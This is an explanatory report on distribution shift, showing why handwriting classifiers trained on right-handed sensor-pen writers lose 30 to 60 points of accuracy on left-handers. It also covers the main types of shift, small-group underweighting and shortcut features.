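# Why classifiers trained on one population fail on users from another: distribution shift and the case of left-handed writers

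## What does it mean for a user to be out of distribution?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, as spam filters and handwriting readers do. Developers usually build one by collecting examples labeled with the right answers and running an algorithm that adjusts the program until its answers match most of the labels. The program can therefore work well for people like those who supplied the examples and badly for others.

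Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives in use. The people who produced the training data are the training population. A user is out of distribution if their inputs are rare or absent in the training data, or if their inputs relate to the classes differently than the training population's do.

Handwriting offers a clear case. A sensor pen is a ballpoint pen that records acceleration, rotation, magnetic field and tip force while someone writes on ordinary paper. *Uncertainty-aware Evaluation of Time-Series Classification for Online Handwriting Recognition with Domain Shift* (Klaß, Lorenz and colleagues, 2022) uses sensor-pen recordings from 119 right-handed and nine left-handed people, each asked to write the English alphabet six times. Models trained only on the right-handers to identify letters from the pen's signals did far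 worse on the left-handers. A good test score gave no protection against this because of what a test score measures.

### Fitting and testing a classifier

Write x for the input and y for the correct class. For the pen, x is a grid of sensor readings (13 streams at 64 moments, so 832 numbers per letter) and y is the letter. The classifier is a function f that turns x into a guess, f(x). Its loss L is 0 when the guess is right and 1 when it is wrong. Fitting means searching for the version of f with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

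training error = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

This is empirical risk minimisation. In practice the algorithm minimises a smoother substitute for the number of mistakes, because the count itself provides little information about which way to adjust f.

Developers care about the error on inputs that have not arrived yet. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, write this expected error as an average over the joint distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each combination of input and class turns up:

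expected error = Σ over y of ∫ L(y, f(x)) P(x, y) dx

With this loss, the expected error is simply the probability of a wrong answer.

Nobody knows P(x, y) exactly, so developers estimate the expected error from a sample. The training error is too low because the fitting procedure chose f to make it small. Developers instead hold some examples back from training and count the mistakes on those. If the held-out examples are independent draws from P(x, y), the estimate can be accurate. With 6,000 letters and a true error of 15 per cent, it is typically off by about half a percentage point.

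That precision depends on the assumption that training, test and future data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Identically distributed means that they all come from the same P(x, y). When the people who use the pen follow another distribution, their expected error is an average over that distribution, and the held-out score no longer estimates it. Collecting more held-out letters from the original writers doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the error for writers like them.

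This failure differs from overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidents of its training sample and then errs on new data from the same population, so an ordinary held-out test exposes the problem. It also differs from an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an input to cause a mistake, because left-handed writers are not trying to fool the classifier.

### Which part of the distribution changes

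Hidetoshi Shimodaira defined covariate shift in 2000, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* ("covariate" means an input variable). The broader term "dataset shift" comes from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Dataset shift is any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, and this report uses "distribution shift" to mean the same thing.

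The types of shift follow from two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

P(x) is how often an input x occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability of each class y given that input. P(y) is how often a class occurs, and P(x | y) is the distribution of inputs within that class.

| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The class probabilities for a given input |
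| Label shift | How often each class occurs | The inputs within each class |
| Concept shift | The class probabilities for a given input | Nothing need stay the same; stricter definitions fix the frequency of inputs |
| Subpopulation shift | The share of each group | The joint distribution within each group |

Some people draw a bar through the stem of a seven. If one in ten training writers does this but nine in ten users do, the result is covariate shift. A barred seven is a seven in both populations, but the expected error on users gives much more weight to a shape with few training examples. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the 2009 book, argues that a change in P(x) is harmless if the model already has the right P(y | x) everywhere. It does harm when the model is too simple for that. A straight line fitted to curved data will sit closest to the curve where the training points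 were dense, and may be far off elsewhere.

Covariate shift can also raise the error of even the best possible classifier, by making ambiguous inputs more common. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, a single input variable clusters around −2 and 2 in training and around −1 and 1 in use, while the boundary between the classes stays at 0. Each cluster has a variance of 0.5, so inputs at the boundary become about twenty times as common.

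Label shift is a difference between two datasets that comes entirely from how often each class appears. For example, people who write out the alphabet produce every letter equally often, whereas in ordinary English "u" is nearly three times as common as "v". Suppose the same hasty movement appears in one "u" in ten and one "v" in ten. That movement is equally likely to be either letter in the alphabet exercise, but in running text it is a "u" about three times in four, even though nobody has changed how they write. The types of shift therefore overlap, because the change in letter frequencies also changes how likely the movement is to be each letter.

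In concept shift, the same input has different correct labels in different populations. For example, people in parts of continental Europe write the digit one with a long upstroke, and a reader elsewhere may take the same strokes for a seven. A classifier that receives only the strokes has to be wrong for some writers.

Subpopulation shift is simplest to describe by treating the population as a mixture of groups, as *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) does in its collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts. The overall error is then the average of the groups' errors, weighted by each group's share of the population. Suppose a recogniser gets 10 per cent of letters wrong for right-handers and 50 per cent wrong for left-handers. If 5 per cent of users are left-handed, the overall error is 12 per cent. In a class where half the pupils are left-handed, it is 30 per cent, even though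 the classifier and each group's handwriting are the same.

### Rare, absent, or outside the support

A group may be rare in the training data or missing entirely, and the remedies differ. Left-handed writers were rare in the pen recordings, making up nine of the 128 people (about 7 per cent) and contributing 2,270 of some 33,500 letters. A classifier trained on all the recordings has some evidence about left-handed writing, but its mistakes on those letters add little to the training error.

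If developers train the classifier only on right-handers, the training data contains no left-handers. Koh and colleagues call the task of handling such an unseen group domain generalisation. They treat it separately from subpopulation shift, where every group in the test data also appears in training, but acknowledge that the distinction is not always clear because a group may appear very rarely in training.

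A group absent from the training data may still produce many inputs that lie inside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs that the distribution can produce. Klaß and colleagues suggest that this is partly true of left-handers: the accelerometer near the bottom of the pen should give the same readings for an "i" from either hand, because the movement is a plain downstroke. For other letters, left-handers might turn the pen through angles that no right-handed writer produced.

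Inputs outside the support are the hardest case. Two versions of f can agree on every input the training population could produce, and so have the same training error, yet disagree completely outside that set. Developers can't fix this by giving some training examples more weight, a common correction for covariate shift, because there are no examples from that region to weight. A classifier can succeed there only if some regularity in the training data continues beyond it. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) states that no model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to the training one.

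With real sensors, the support has no sharp edge. Hardly any new letter will match a recorded one in all 832 numbers, so in practice one has to decide how close is close enough, which depends on how one measures the distance between populations.

Groups are usually missing from training data for ordinary reasons. Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out that students at a researcher's own university are easier to recruit than most people. In Storkey's handwriting example, researchers throw out illegible characters while cleaning their data. Some characters are illegible more often than others, so the cleaning changes the mix of characters. It could also leave fewer samples from the people whose writing is hardest to read.

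### Every new writer is a small shift

Regardless of handedness, each person forms letters differently and so has their own joint distribution. How researchers split their data therefore matters. A writer-dependent split puts different samples from the same writers in training and test, while a writer-independent split tests only on writers who don't appear in training.

Klaß and colleagues report results for both writer-dependent and writer-independent tests, using right-handed writers throughout. Their baseline networks classified 84.62 per cent of lowercase letters correctly in the writer-dependent test and 76.85 per cent in the writer-independent one. The figures were 89.89 and 83.01 per cent for capitals, and 70.50 and 64.13 per cent when the two cases were combined into 52 classes. Accuracy was therefore six to eight percentage points lower for new writers, even though they used the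 same hand as everyone in the training data. For the best ensembles, each of which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks, the drop on lowercase letters was ten points.

A writer-dependent score is relevant when everyone who will use the pen has already given samples. For a product sold to new users, the writer-independent score is the better guide, and the higher writer-dependent score is misleading.

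The sample size is also misleading, because letters from one person resemble each other and so are not independent draws from the population. The 2,270 left-handed letters come from only nine people, so they provide very little information about left-handers in general, even though they provide a fair amount about those nine. A writer-independent split also covers only the kinds of writer the researchers recruited. If everyone in the pool is right-handed, the split measures only how much performance drops on a new right-hander.

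### What kind of shift is left-handed writing?

Researchers would answer this question differently because they have never agreed on the terms. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift and found some that require P(y | x) to stay fixed and one that requires it to change. Webb, Lee and colleagues, who work on describing how data change over time, use "concept shift" for any case in which a model learned from one distribution is applied to another.

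Researchers define "out of distribution" in different ways. In research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, it mostly means an input from a new class, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). By that definition a left-handed "a" is in distribution, because the recogniser already has a class for "a". *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, notes that other researchers also count changes of style or context, which would make the left-handed "a" out of distribution.

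*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) proposes a practical way to avoid the ambiguity, which is to call a set of inputs out of distribution if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. This definition is convenient, but it merges the change in distribution with its possible effect on accuracy. In several datasets that Koh and colleagues examined, including Yelp reviews divided by user, the distribution changed but accuracy did not fall appreciably. Being out of distribution puts users at risk of lower accuracy, and only testing the classifier on such users can show whether accuracy falls.

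*Domain Adaptation for Time-Series Classification to Mitigate Covariate Shift* (Ott, Rügamer and colleagues, 2022) shows pen recordings of the digit 5 from a left-handed and a right-handed writer that differ in length and acceleration. Under covariate shift, P(x) differs between the two groups but P(y | x) stays the same. Despite its title, the paper's formal set-up assumes that both differ.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for problems in which the input causes the class. In handwriting, the class causes the input, because a person decides to write an "a" and that decision produces the movement. If left-handers write the same letters equally often but move the pen differently, the change is a concept shift under these definitions. Storkey's chapter offers another possible classification, domain shift, in which the underlying thing is the same in both populations but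 is measured differently, as when two cameras record one scene with different brightness curves.

Differences between real groups usually combine these types of shift. Left-handers may make some movements more often than right-handers do, use others for a different letter, and make a few that no right-hander makes. Researchers who call the whole difference "covariate shift" are assuming that a given pen signal stands for the same letter in both groups. They can test that assumption with labelled letters from both groups, but only where the groups' signals overlap. For signals that only left-handers produce, the right-handed data contain no P(y | x) to compare with.

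## What happened when a recogniser trained on right-handed writers met left-handed ones?

In tests published in 2022, researchers gave letters handwritten by left-handers to networks trained only on right-handers' writing. Accuracy was 30 to 43 percentage points lower than on new right-handed writers, and the drop was larger for digits and arithmetic signs. This is partly because left- and right-handers move a pen differently.

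### What the writing hand changes

English runs from left to right, and a pen usually leans towards the hand that holds it, so a right-hander pulls the tip along the line while a left-hander pushes it. Left-handers may also turn the page the other way to keep the wrist comfortable, and some draw horizontal strokes, such as the bar of a "t", from right to left. Prappo, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-independent handedness identification from offline Bangla handwriting under controlled acquisition*, suggest that the two groups may differ in how they hold the pen, rotate the page and move across a line.

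Left-handers write much the same letters as right-handers, not mirror images of them, and a reader can recognise an "a" without knowing which hand wrote it. A sensor pen, however, measures only what happens to the pen, not the marks on the paper, and these measurements can differ greatly between two people who write the same shape.

The reason lies in the accelerometer, which measures both gravity and the pen's movement along three axes fixed to the pen. Suppose a right-hander holds the pen still, leaning 30 degrees from upright towards the right. Gravity produces a total reading of 9.8 m/s², with a component of 4.9 m/s² along the pen's sideways axis. If a left-hander holds the pen with the same side facing forward but leans it 30 degrees to the left, that axis reads −4.9 m/s². The classifier therefore receives different numbers before either person writes anything. Klaß and colleagues did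 not normalise the sensor readings before training, so an offset like this would have reached their networks unchanged.

The other motion sensors' readings also depend on how the writer holds the pen. A gyroscope measures how fast the pen turns about each axis, so a wrist that rolls the opposite way reverses the sign of some readings. A magnetometer measures the direction of the surrounding magnetic field relative to the pen, so its readings change with the lean of the pen and the direction the writer is facing.

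### The pen and the people who used it

*Benchmarking Online Sequence-to-Sequence and Character-based Handwriting Recognition from IMU-Enhanced Pens* (Ott, Rügamer and colleagues, 2022) describes the pen, which was developed by the German pen manufacturer STABILO. It has two accelerometers, one near the tip and one towards the back, as well as a gyroscope and a magnetometer. Each of these four sensors has three axes, and a fifth sensor measures the force of the tip on the paper. Together they provide the 13 streams of data, each with 100 readings a second.

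The letters recorded with this pen make up a dataset called OnHW-chars, with OnHW short for "online handwriting". "Online" here means that the computer receives the movement of the pen over time, rather than only an image of the finished writing, as in "offline" recognition. The 119 right-handers supplied 31,275 of the letters, and the nine left-handers supplied the rest. All the writers were adults, although one aim of the research is to help schoolchildren learn to write.

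Left-handers make up 10.6 per cent of people, according to Ott and colleagues, but only 7 per cent of the writers in OnHW-chars. Even a proportional sample of 128 people would have contained just 13 or 14 of them, so matching the population's proportions does not guarantee enough examples of a minority's handwriting.

The nine left-handed writers also contributed unequally. Most supplied about 208 letters each, but one supplied 524, or 23 per cent of the total, so that person's habits strongly influence any average taken over letters.

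### The drop in accuracy

Klaß and colleagues trained networks on right-handers only, then tested them on right-handers who had supplied no training data and on the left-handers. The networks' first layers are convolutional and detect short patterns in the sensor streams, which later layers combine over the whole letter. SWAG (Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian) gave the best results on the new right-handers. It fits a normal distribution to the values that a network's internal settings take during training, then averages the predictions of several networks drawn from that distribution.

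Felix Ott, a co-author of that study, also led the domain adaptation paper from the previous section. Domain adaptation means adjusting a model or its features to suit a different population. Before trying any adjustment, Ott and colleagues ran the same basic comparison with a different network. They repeated it on two 15-class sets of digits and arithmetic signs. In one set people wrote the symbols separately, and in the other the researchers cut them out of whole equations.

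The table gives accuracy in per cent. Chance is the score from guessing at random among the classes.

| Test | Chance | New right-handers | Left-handers | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase, Klaß and colleagues | 3.8 | 76.96 | 44.19 | 32.8 |
| Uppercase, Klaß and colleagues | 3.8 | 82.21 | 48.54 | 33.7 |
| Both cases, Klaß and colleagues | 1.9 | 66.12 | 36.20 | 29.9 |
| Lowercase, Ott and colleagues | 3.8 | 79.48 | 45.80 | 33.7 |
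| Uppercase, Ott and colleagues | 3.8 | 85.60 | 45.97 | 39.6 |
| Both cases, Ott and colleagues | 1.9 | 68.06 | 25.19 | 42.9 |
| Separate symbols, Ott and colleagues | 6.7 | 79.51 | 19.18 | 60.3 |
| Symbols from equations, Ott and colleagues | 6.7 | 83.88 | 33.52 | 50.4 |

The networks did much better than guessing on left-handers' writing. Their 44 per cent accuracy on lowercase letters was more than 11 times the chance rate, so some of what they learned from right-handers also applied to left-handers.

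It would still be a poor basis for a product. If mistakes on different letters were independent, a recogniser with 77 per cent accuracy would get every letter of a five-letter word right 27 per cent of the time, and one with 44 per cent accuracy less than 2 per cent of the time. A dictionary could correct some of the misread words, but there would be much more to correct for left-handers.

The two papers share several authors and use the same nine left-handed people for the letters, so they don't independently confirm each other. If those nine are unusual, both sets of results are skewed in the same direction. The second paper does add evidence that the drop doesn't depend on one type of network.

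The size of the drop seems to vary with the network. On the 52-class task, the two networks differ by two points on new right-handers but by 11 points on left-handers, and the one that does better on right-handers does worse on left-handers. The papers may have tested on different selections of the left-handed letters, which could account for part of the difference on left-handers.

Some of the tests are also very small. The separate symbols come from 27 right-handers and four left-handers, and the recogniser got 14 of the 73 left-handed test samples right (19.18 per cent). With so few samples, the 60-point drop, the largest in the table, is also the least precise.

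All these results describe networks from 2022, so we can't tell from them whether recognisers built since then do better or worse on left-handers.

### Two traps in the adaptation paper

Ott and colleagues reverse the usual meanings of "source" and "target", which makes the tables in their adaptation paper easy to misread. In most research on domain adaptation, the source is the population that supplied the main training data and the target is the new population. Ott and colleagues call the left-handed data the source and the right-handed data the target, because their method converts left-handed data into a form that suits the right-handed model. The table above shows their scores for source data in the target model, meaning left-handers' letters in a network trained on right-handers.

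The paper also has a row labelled "without transformation", with accuracies of 3.60 per cent for lowercase, 3.87 for uppercase and 3.03 for both cases together. These figures come from a different test. They don't measure how the right-handed network does on unadjusted left-handed letters, though they look as if they do, so they aren't evidence that it does no better than chance.

The adaptation method uses two networks, one trained on left-handed writers and the other on right-handed writers. The early layers of the left-handed network turn a letter into features, intermediate numbers that summarise the signal. A transformation converts these features, and the final layers of the right-handed network use the result to identify the letter. Without the transformation, the left-handed network's features go directly into the right-handed network's final layers.

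Such a combination can fail even if the two groups write identically. Separately trained networks need not store the same information in the same place, so the final layers may receive numbers they cannot use. The results for separate symbols also show that this row does not measure the plain drop, because the mismatched combination scored 36.92 per cent there, well above the 19.18 per cent of the right-handed network on its own. The direct test is much better evidence of a shift between the groups than the failures without transformation, which Ott and colleagues take as proof of one.

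A smaller discrepancy is which network produced the right-handed scores. The adaptation paper says it was one with a bidirectional memory unit, which reads the signal forwards and backwards. The benchmark paper by Ott and colleagues lists the same scores for a network with a one-directional unit, and gives 80.00, 85.64 and 68.44 per cent for the bidirectional one. The drop changes by about half a point at most, whichever label is correct.

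### How much of the gap comes from handedness?

Any new writer is harder for a recogniser than one it has trained on, so left-handers might be harder partly because they are new. Klaß and colleagues also tested SWAG on familiar right-handers, which separates the effect of being new from that of being left-handed. Accuracy on lowercase letters was 84.44 per cent for familiar right-handers, 76.96 for new right-handers and 44.19 for left-handers, a drop of 7.5 points for being new and a further 32.8 for being left-handed. In each of the three letter tasks, the second drop was between four and six times the first.

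Networks trained for the writer-dependent test, where the right-handed test writers also appear in the training data, did no better on left-handers overall. They scored 42.55 per cent on lowercase letters, 49.87 on uppercase and 33.68 on both together, all within three points of the figures in the table.

There is good reason to doubt another possible explanation, that the left-handers' letters are simply harder to recognise. In the adaptation paper, Ott and colleagues fitted networks to left-handed data and tested them on other letters by the same left-handers. Accuracy was 94.70 per cent for lowercase, 91.90 for uppercase and 82.80 for both combined, compared with 88.85, 92.15 and 78.17 for right-handers. The left-handers' signals therefore contain enough information to identify the letters. The scores don't show that left-handers write more clearly, because a network has an easier task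 when it has only nine people's habits to learn.

More surprisingly, networks trained on left-handed data scored only 43.60 per cent on lowercase letters, 43.62 on uppercase and 32.00 on both when tested on left-handers who were not in the training data. For single-case letters, that is slightly worse than the networks trained on right-handers. All eight network designs the researchers tried scored between 31 and 44 per cent on lowercase letters.

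Training on left-handers did not solve the problem, which suggests that handedness was not the only cause. One explanation is a lack of data. In the 52-class task, the networks trained on left-handers had 1,538 letters to learn from, all from a handful of people, while those trained on right-handers had 23,319. With so few writers, a network can easily learn their personal habits as if they were features of the letters.

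But the test is weak because it appears to cover only two people, one of whom wrote 72 per cent of the letters. The left-handed test set has 732 letters. Based on the letter counts in the adaptation paper, the only combination of writers that gives this total is the person who supplied 524 letters and one of those who supplied 208. Ott and colleagues describe the person who supplied 524 as an outlier who wrote inconsistently, so the low scores may be due more to this writer than to left-handedness.

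These networks may not have learned from left-handers alone, either. In the benchmark paper, Ott and colleagues say they took networks already trained on right-handers and trained them further on left-handed data. Their scores for familiar left-handers are identical to those in the adaptation paper, which suggests that both papers describe the same networks. If so, even training on 119 right-handers and then on some left-handers was not enough to prepare the networks for the two test writers.

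The tests on symbols gave the opposite result, and left-handed training data seems to have helped a great deal. Networks trained on left-handed data scored 54.00 per cent on separate symbols by a new left-hander and 51.50 per cent on symbols from equations, while networks trained on right-handers scored 19.18 and 33.52 per cent. However, according to the sample counts, each test used only one writer, the fourth of the four left-handers, so the results provide little evidence about anyone else.

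Recognition of whole words also depended on the individual writer. For one test in the benchmark paper, two left-handers each wrote the same 500 words. Ott and colleagues measured the character error rate, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the output, divided by the number of characters in the text. When both left-handers were in the training and test sets, the rate was 15.32 per cent, slightly better than the 17.16 per cent for right-handers. When the network was trained on one left-hander and tested on the other, the rate was 81.43 per cent, against 27.80 per cent for right-handers who were not in the training set, so training on one left-hander's writing evidently did very little to help the network read the other's.

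A useful control would be to train a network on seven right-handers and test it on new right-handers. If it also scored about 44 per cent on lowercase letters, a shortage of training writers alone could explain the left-handed networks' poor results. If it scored much higher, that would suggest left-handers differ from one another more than right-handers do.

The networks in the first table had plenty of training data and handled new right-handers well. Their failure on left-handers therefore means that the left-handers' signals differed from the right-handers' in ways that mattered for telling letters apart. The shortage of left-handed training data does not explain this failure, but it does explain why the obvious remedy, a separate left-handed model, did not work for letters.

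Nine people are enough to show that the drop exists but not to measure it accurately. If accuracy varied between left-handers with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average for nine of them would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin would be about 23, still less than the observed drop of 33. These margins assume random selection, but volunteers for a pen study are not a random sample.

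Recording conditions could also contribute to the drop. In tests on equations written by right-handers, Ott and colleagues found that removing the magnetometer reduced the error rate for whole equations from 69.21 to 63.48 per cent for new writers, but made almost no difference for familiar ones. They attribute this to the magnetic field, which changes with the place of recording. The averages varied by about eight points between splits of the data, so the improvement is suggestive at best. Still, a network can learn the magnetic field of a room along with the writer's movements, which would add to the drop if the left-handers sat in different places from most right-handers.

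Klaß and colleagues conclude that performance is only partly related to handedness. They suggest that every writer has a personal style that affects the gyroscope and magnetometer in particular, and that left-handers also share a style that the networks never learned from right-handers. The results fit both parts of that explanation, but there were too few left-handers to determine how much each part contributes.

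### Why some letters survive

Klaß and colleagues suggest that plain downward strokes, such as the "i" mentioned in the previous section, helped the networks recognise some left-handers' writing because these strokes should produce the same accelerometer readings from either hand.

This can only be a small part of the answer. If a network recognised every left-handed "i" and guessed at random on the other 25 lowercase letters, its accuracy would be about 7.5 per cent. To reach 44 per cent this way, it would have to recognise about 11 of the 26 letters perfectly. More probably, it recognises many letters some of the time, because part of the movement is the same for both hands or because some left-handers hold the pen much as right-handers do.

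The accelerometer's axes turn with the pen, so the same downward stroke produces the same readings only if the pen has the same orientation. Orientation matters less for the force sensor, which records when the tip presses on the paper and how hard. The number of separate strokes in a letter and the pauses between them could therefore be similar for left-handed and right-handed writers. Ott and colleagues found that removing the force sensor raised the error substantially, because the sensor helps a network separate strokes. They tested this on equations written by right-handers, so we can only guess whether force explains why some left-handed letters were still recognised.

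The networks separate letters by movement more than by appearance. On right-handed writers, Klaß and colleagues found that the networks confused letters made with similar movements, such as "u" and "v", "h" and "n", and "r" and "v". They found no sign of confusion between "i" and "j", which look alike.

That helps explain how a change of hand can cause so many errors. The difference between an "n" and an "h" is mainly the length of one stroke. If a left-hander's grip alters the readings by more than this difference, the network may misclassify the letter, even though it is clear on the page. Letters with a distinctive movement can vary more before the network misclassifies them.

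Adding more classes reduces that room. In the 52-class task, the network often confused the capital and small forms of a letter, such as "U" and "u", whose movements differ mainly in size. It also confused capital "I" with small "l". Both are simple downward strokes, which should differ least between right-handed and left-handed writers, so a letter can be written the same way by both groups and still be hard to recognise.

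### What remains in an image of the page

An image-based recogniser works from a scan or photograph, so it has no data on pen angle or stroke order. A horizontal stroke drawn from right to left leaves nearly the same mark as one drawn from left to right. Much of the difference between left-handed and right-handed writing may therefore be lost before the image reaches the classifier.

Prappo and colleagues tested how much evidence of a writer's handedness remains in handwritten Bangla. They recruited 42 writers, half of them left-handed, and had each one copy six set paragraphs and write two of their own. Everyone used pens and paper from a common supply. They photographed all the pages with one smartphone in a single session, alternating between blocks of left- and right-handed writers. Without these precautions, a classifier could tell the groups apart by their pens or the lighting.

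The classifier had to decide whether a page was written with the left or right hand. The researchers kept all pages by the test writers out of the training data, because a classifier can otherwise succeed by recognising the writer. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on left-handers and on right-handers. Guessing scores 50 per cent on this measure.

Prappo and colleagues' most successful method divides the page into a grid and records the direction of edges and the amount of ink in each cell. It reached 77.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 67.7 to 86.5. To check whether this was luck, they shuffled the handedness labels among the writers 999 times and repeated the whole analysis each time. None of the shuffled versions did as well, so a photograph contains some information about the writing hand.

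Part of that information is how dark the ink is. Right-handers' strokes were darker in the middle than left-handers' strokes of the same width, which may mean that right-handers pressed harder. Seven measures of brightness, without any information about letter shapes, gave an accuracy of 66.4 per cent. The lighting changed during the six-hour session, but correcting for the time of each photograph barely affected the results. When the researchers removed the influence of ink density and brightness, the accuracy of the best method fell to 64.5 per cent.

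The evidence from shape is weaker. A method that used only the outlines and directions of strokes reached 60.8 per cent, but shuffled labels did at least as well about 9 per cent of the time. The full set of outline directions alone reached 51.3 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Backward-leaning strokes made up 24.1 per cent of right-handers' near-vertical writing and 22.2 per cent of left-handers'. Prappo and colleagues found this difference after the main analysis and say that it needs confirmation with new writers.

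This suggests that an image-based recogniser might lose less accuracy on left-handers than the pen did. Darker ink is unlikely to turn one character into another, and the differences in shape appear small. However, Prappo and colleagues tested whether a classifier could identify the writing hand, not whether it could read the characters. A recogniser could be equally accurate for both groups even if their writing is easy to tell apart. It could also misread a few similar characters because of a difference too small to reveal the hand. To find out, researchers would need to train a recogniser on right-handers' pages and count its mistakes on left-handers' characters.

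## Why does a classifier learn rules that hold only for its training group?

Training selects the rule with the lowest average error on the training examples, whether or not it works for anyone else. The pen networks learned rules that worked much better for right-handers outside the training set than for left-handers. Four mechanisms can produce such a rule, and they can operate together. Adding more data from the same kind of writer fixes none of them.

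### Inputs that the training data doesn't cover

For an input outside the support, any answer leaves the training error unchanged.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes "n" from "h" by computing a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and outputs "n" when the score is positive. The input x₁ measures a stroke, and x₂ is the pen's sideways accelerometer reading. If every right-hander in the training data held the pen so that x₂ was exactly 0, then w₂x₂ is 0 for every training letter, and the training error is the same whatever w₂ is.

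Developers usually train by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. The step for each weight is proportional to its input, so w₂ stays at its starting value, which is normally random. Consider a left-hander's "n" with w₁x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −4.9. If w₂ started at 0.1, the score is 0.51 and the classifier answers correctly. If w₂ started at 0.3, the score is −0.47 and it answers "h". Both versions are equally accurate on right-handers, and the random starting value alone determines which one the left-hander gets.

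Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a general version of this for logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted inputs as in the example. If the training inputs leave some directions empty and the training loss has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable step size ends at

final weights = w* + (the part of the starting weights at right angles to every training input)

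The training data completely determines w* and has no effect on the second term. Two classifiers with different starting weights therefore give the same output for every input within the directions covered by the training data, but can give different outputs for inputs outside them.

Real sensor data usually varies at least slightly in every direction, and neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum. Training changes a network's outputs for unfamiliar inputs too, because all inputs pass through the same weights. But if those outputs get worse, the training error doesn't rise, so training doesn't correct them.

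A network's design also affects how it classifies inputs outside the support. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved to other positions, because it had learned to classify by location and ignore shape. This network had separate weights for each part of the picture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors everywhere, would have avoided the mistake.

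### A small group counts for little in the average

A group in the training data can still have little influence on what a classifier learns, because errors on that group's examples count only in proportion to their share of the data. Left-handers wrote 6.8 per cent of the letters in the full set of pen recordings, so a network could get half of those letters wrong and add only 3.4 percentage points to its training error.

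Each group's share of the training data matters when a classifier has limited capacity, meaning that it can't fit every training example. Suppose left-handed writers produced 6.8 per cent of the training letters, and one adjustment would correct 5 per cent of the right-handed letters but spoil 50 per cent of the left-handed ones. The adjustment would remove 4.7 percentage points of overall error and add 3.4, so training favours it.

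Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured how classifiers lose accuracy on small groups, using a dataset called Waterbirds. They pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, usually putting waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The classifier has to identify which kind of bird is in the picture. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2 per cent) show a waterbird on land, so a network that gets all of them wrong can still be almost 99 per cent accurate in training.

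To limit the network's capacity, the researchers applied a strong penalty on large weights. The network then classified 97.6 per cent of the training images correctly, but only 35.7 per cent of those in its worst group. On test images the figures were 95.7 and 21.3 per cent. The network had never fitted the rare group during training, so its low test accuracy on that group was not just a failure to generalize. Because the group was rare, its errors barely lowered the average accuracy.

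Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, though. With the usual, much weaker penalty, the same type of network classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Its test accuracy averaged 97.3 per cent but was only 60.0 per cent on the worst group. A large network can fit a minority's training examples without learning anything that helps it classify new ones from that minority. How this happens depends on which cues the network uses.

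### A cue that works for most people

A shortcut feature is an input cue that predicts the class in the training population but not reliably outside it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals and did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token that appeared on the scan. Since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, the network could guess the diagnosis reasonably well from the hospital alone.

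A held-out test drawn from the training distribution can't expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that succeed on data from the training distribution but fail elsewhere. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no common formal definition, and that some identify shortcuts by how easily a small alteration to the input disrupts them.

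An invented example with two cues shows how average error can select a shortcut. Suppose the direction of a stroke identifies a letter for 98 per cent of right-handed samples but only 30 per cent of left-handed ones. The shape of the letter identifies it for 85 per cent of both. The classifier must use one cue for everybody. If left-handers supply 10 per cent of the training data, direction scores

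0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 30 = 91.2 per cent

and shape scores 85. Average error therefore selects direction. Right-handers gain 13 points from this choice, and left-handers lose 55.

| Left-handers in training | Direction (%) | Shape (%) | Cue with the lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0 | 85.0 | Direction |
| 10% | 91.2 | 85.0 | Direction |
| 20% | 84.4 | 85.0 | Shape |
| 50% | 64.0 | 85.0 | Shape |

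The score for direction falls by 0.68 points for each percentage point of left-handers, so shape scores higher only when they make up more than about 19 per cent of the data. Left-handers are 10.6 per cent of the population, so a developer who recruited them in exact proportion would still get a classifier that used direction and failed most of them.

The training in this example worked as intended. Direction is the better cue for the average writer in the data, so removing it would lower the test score. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar result for a family of regression models, which have a trade-off between reliance on a misleading feature and test loss. Relying on the feature can therefore improve performance within the training distribution.

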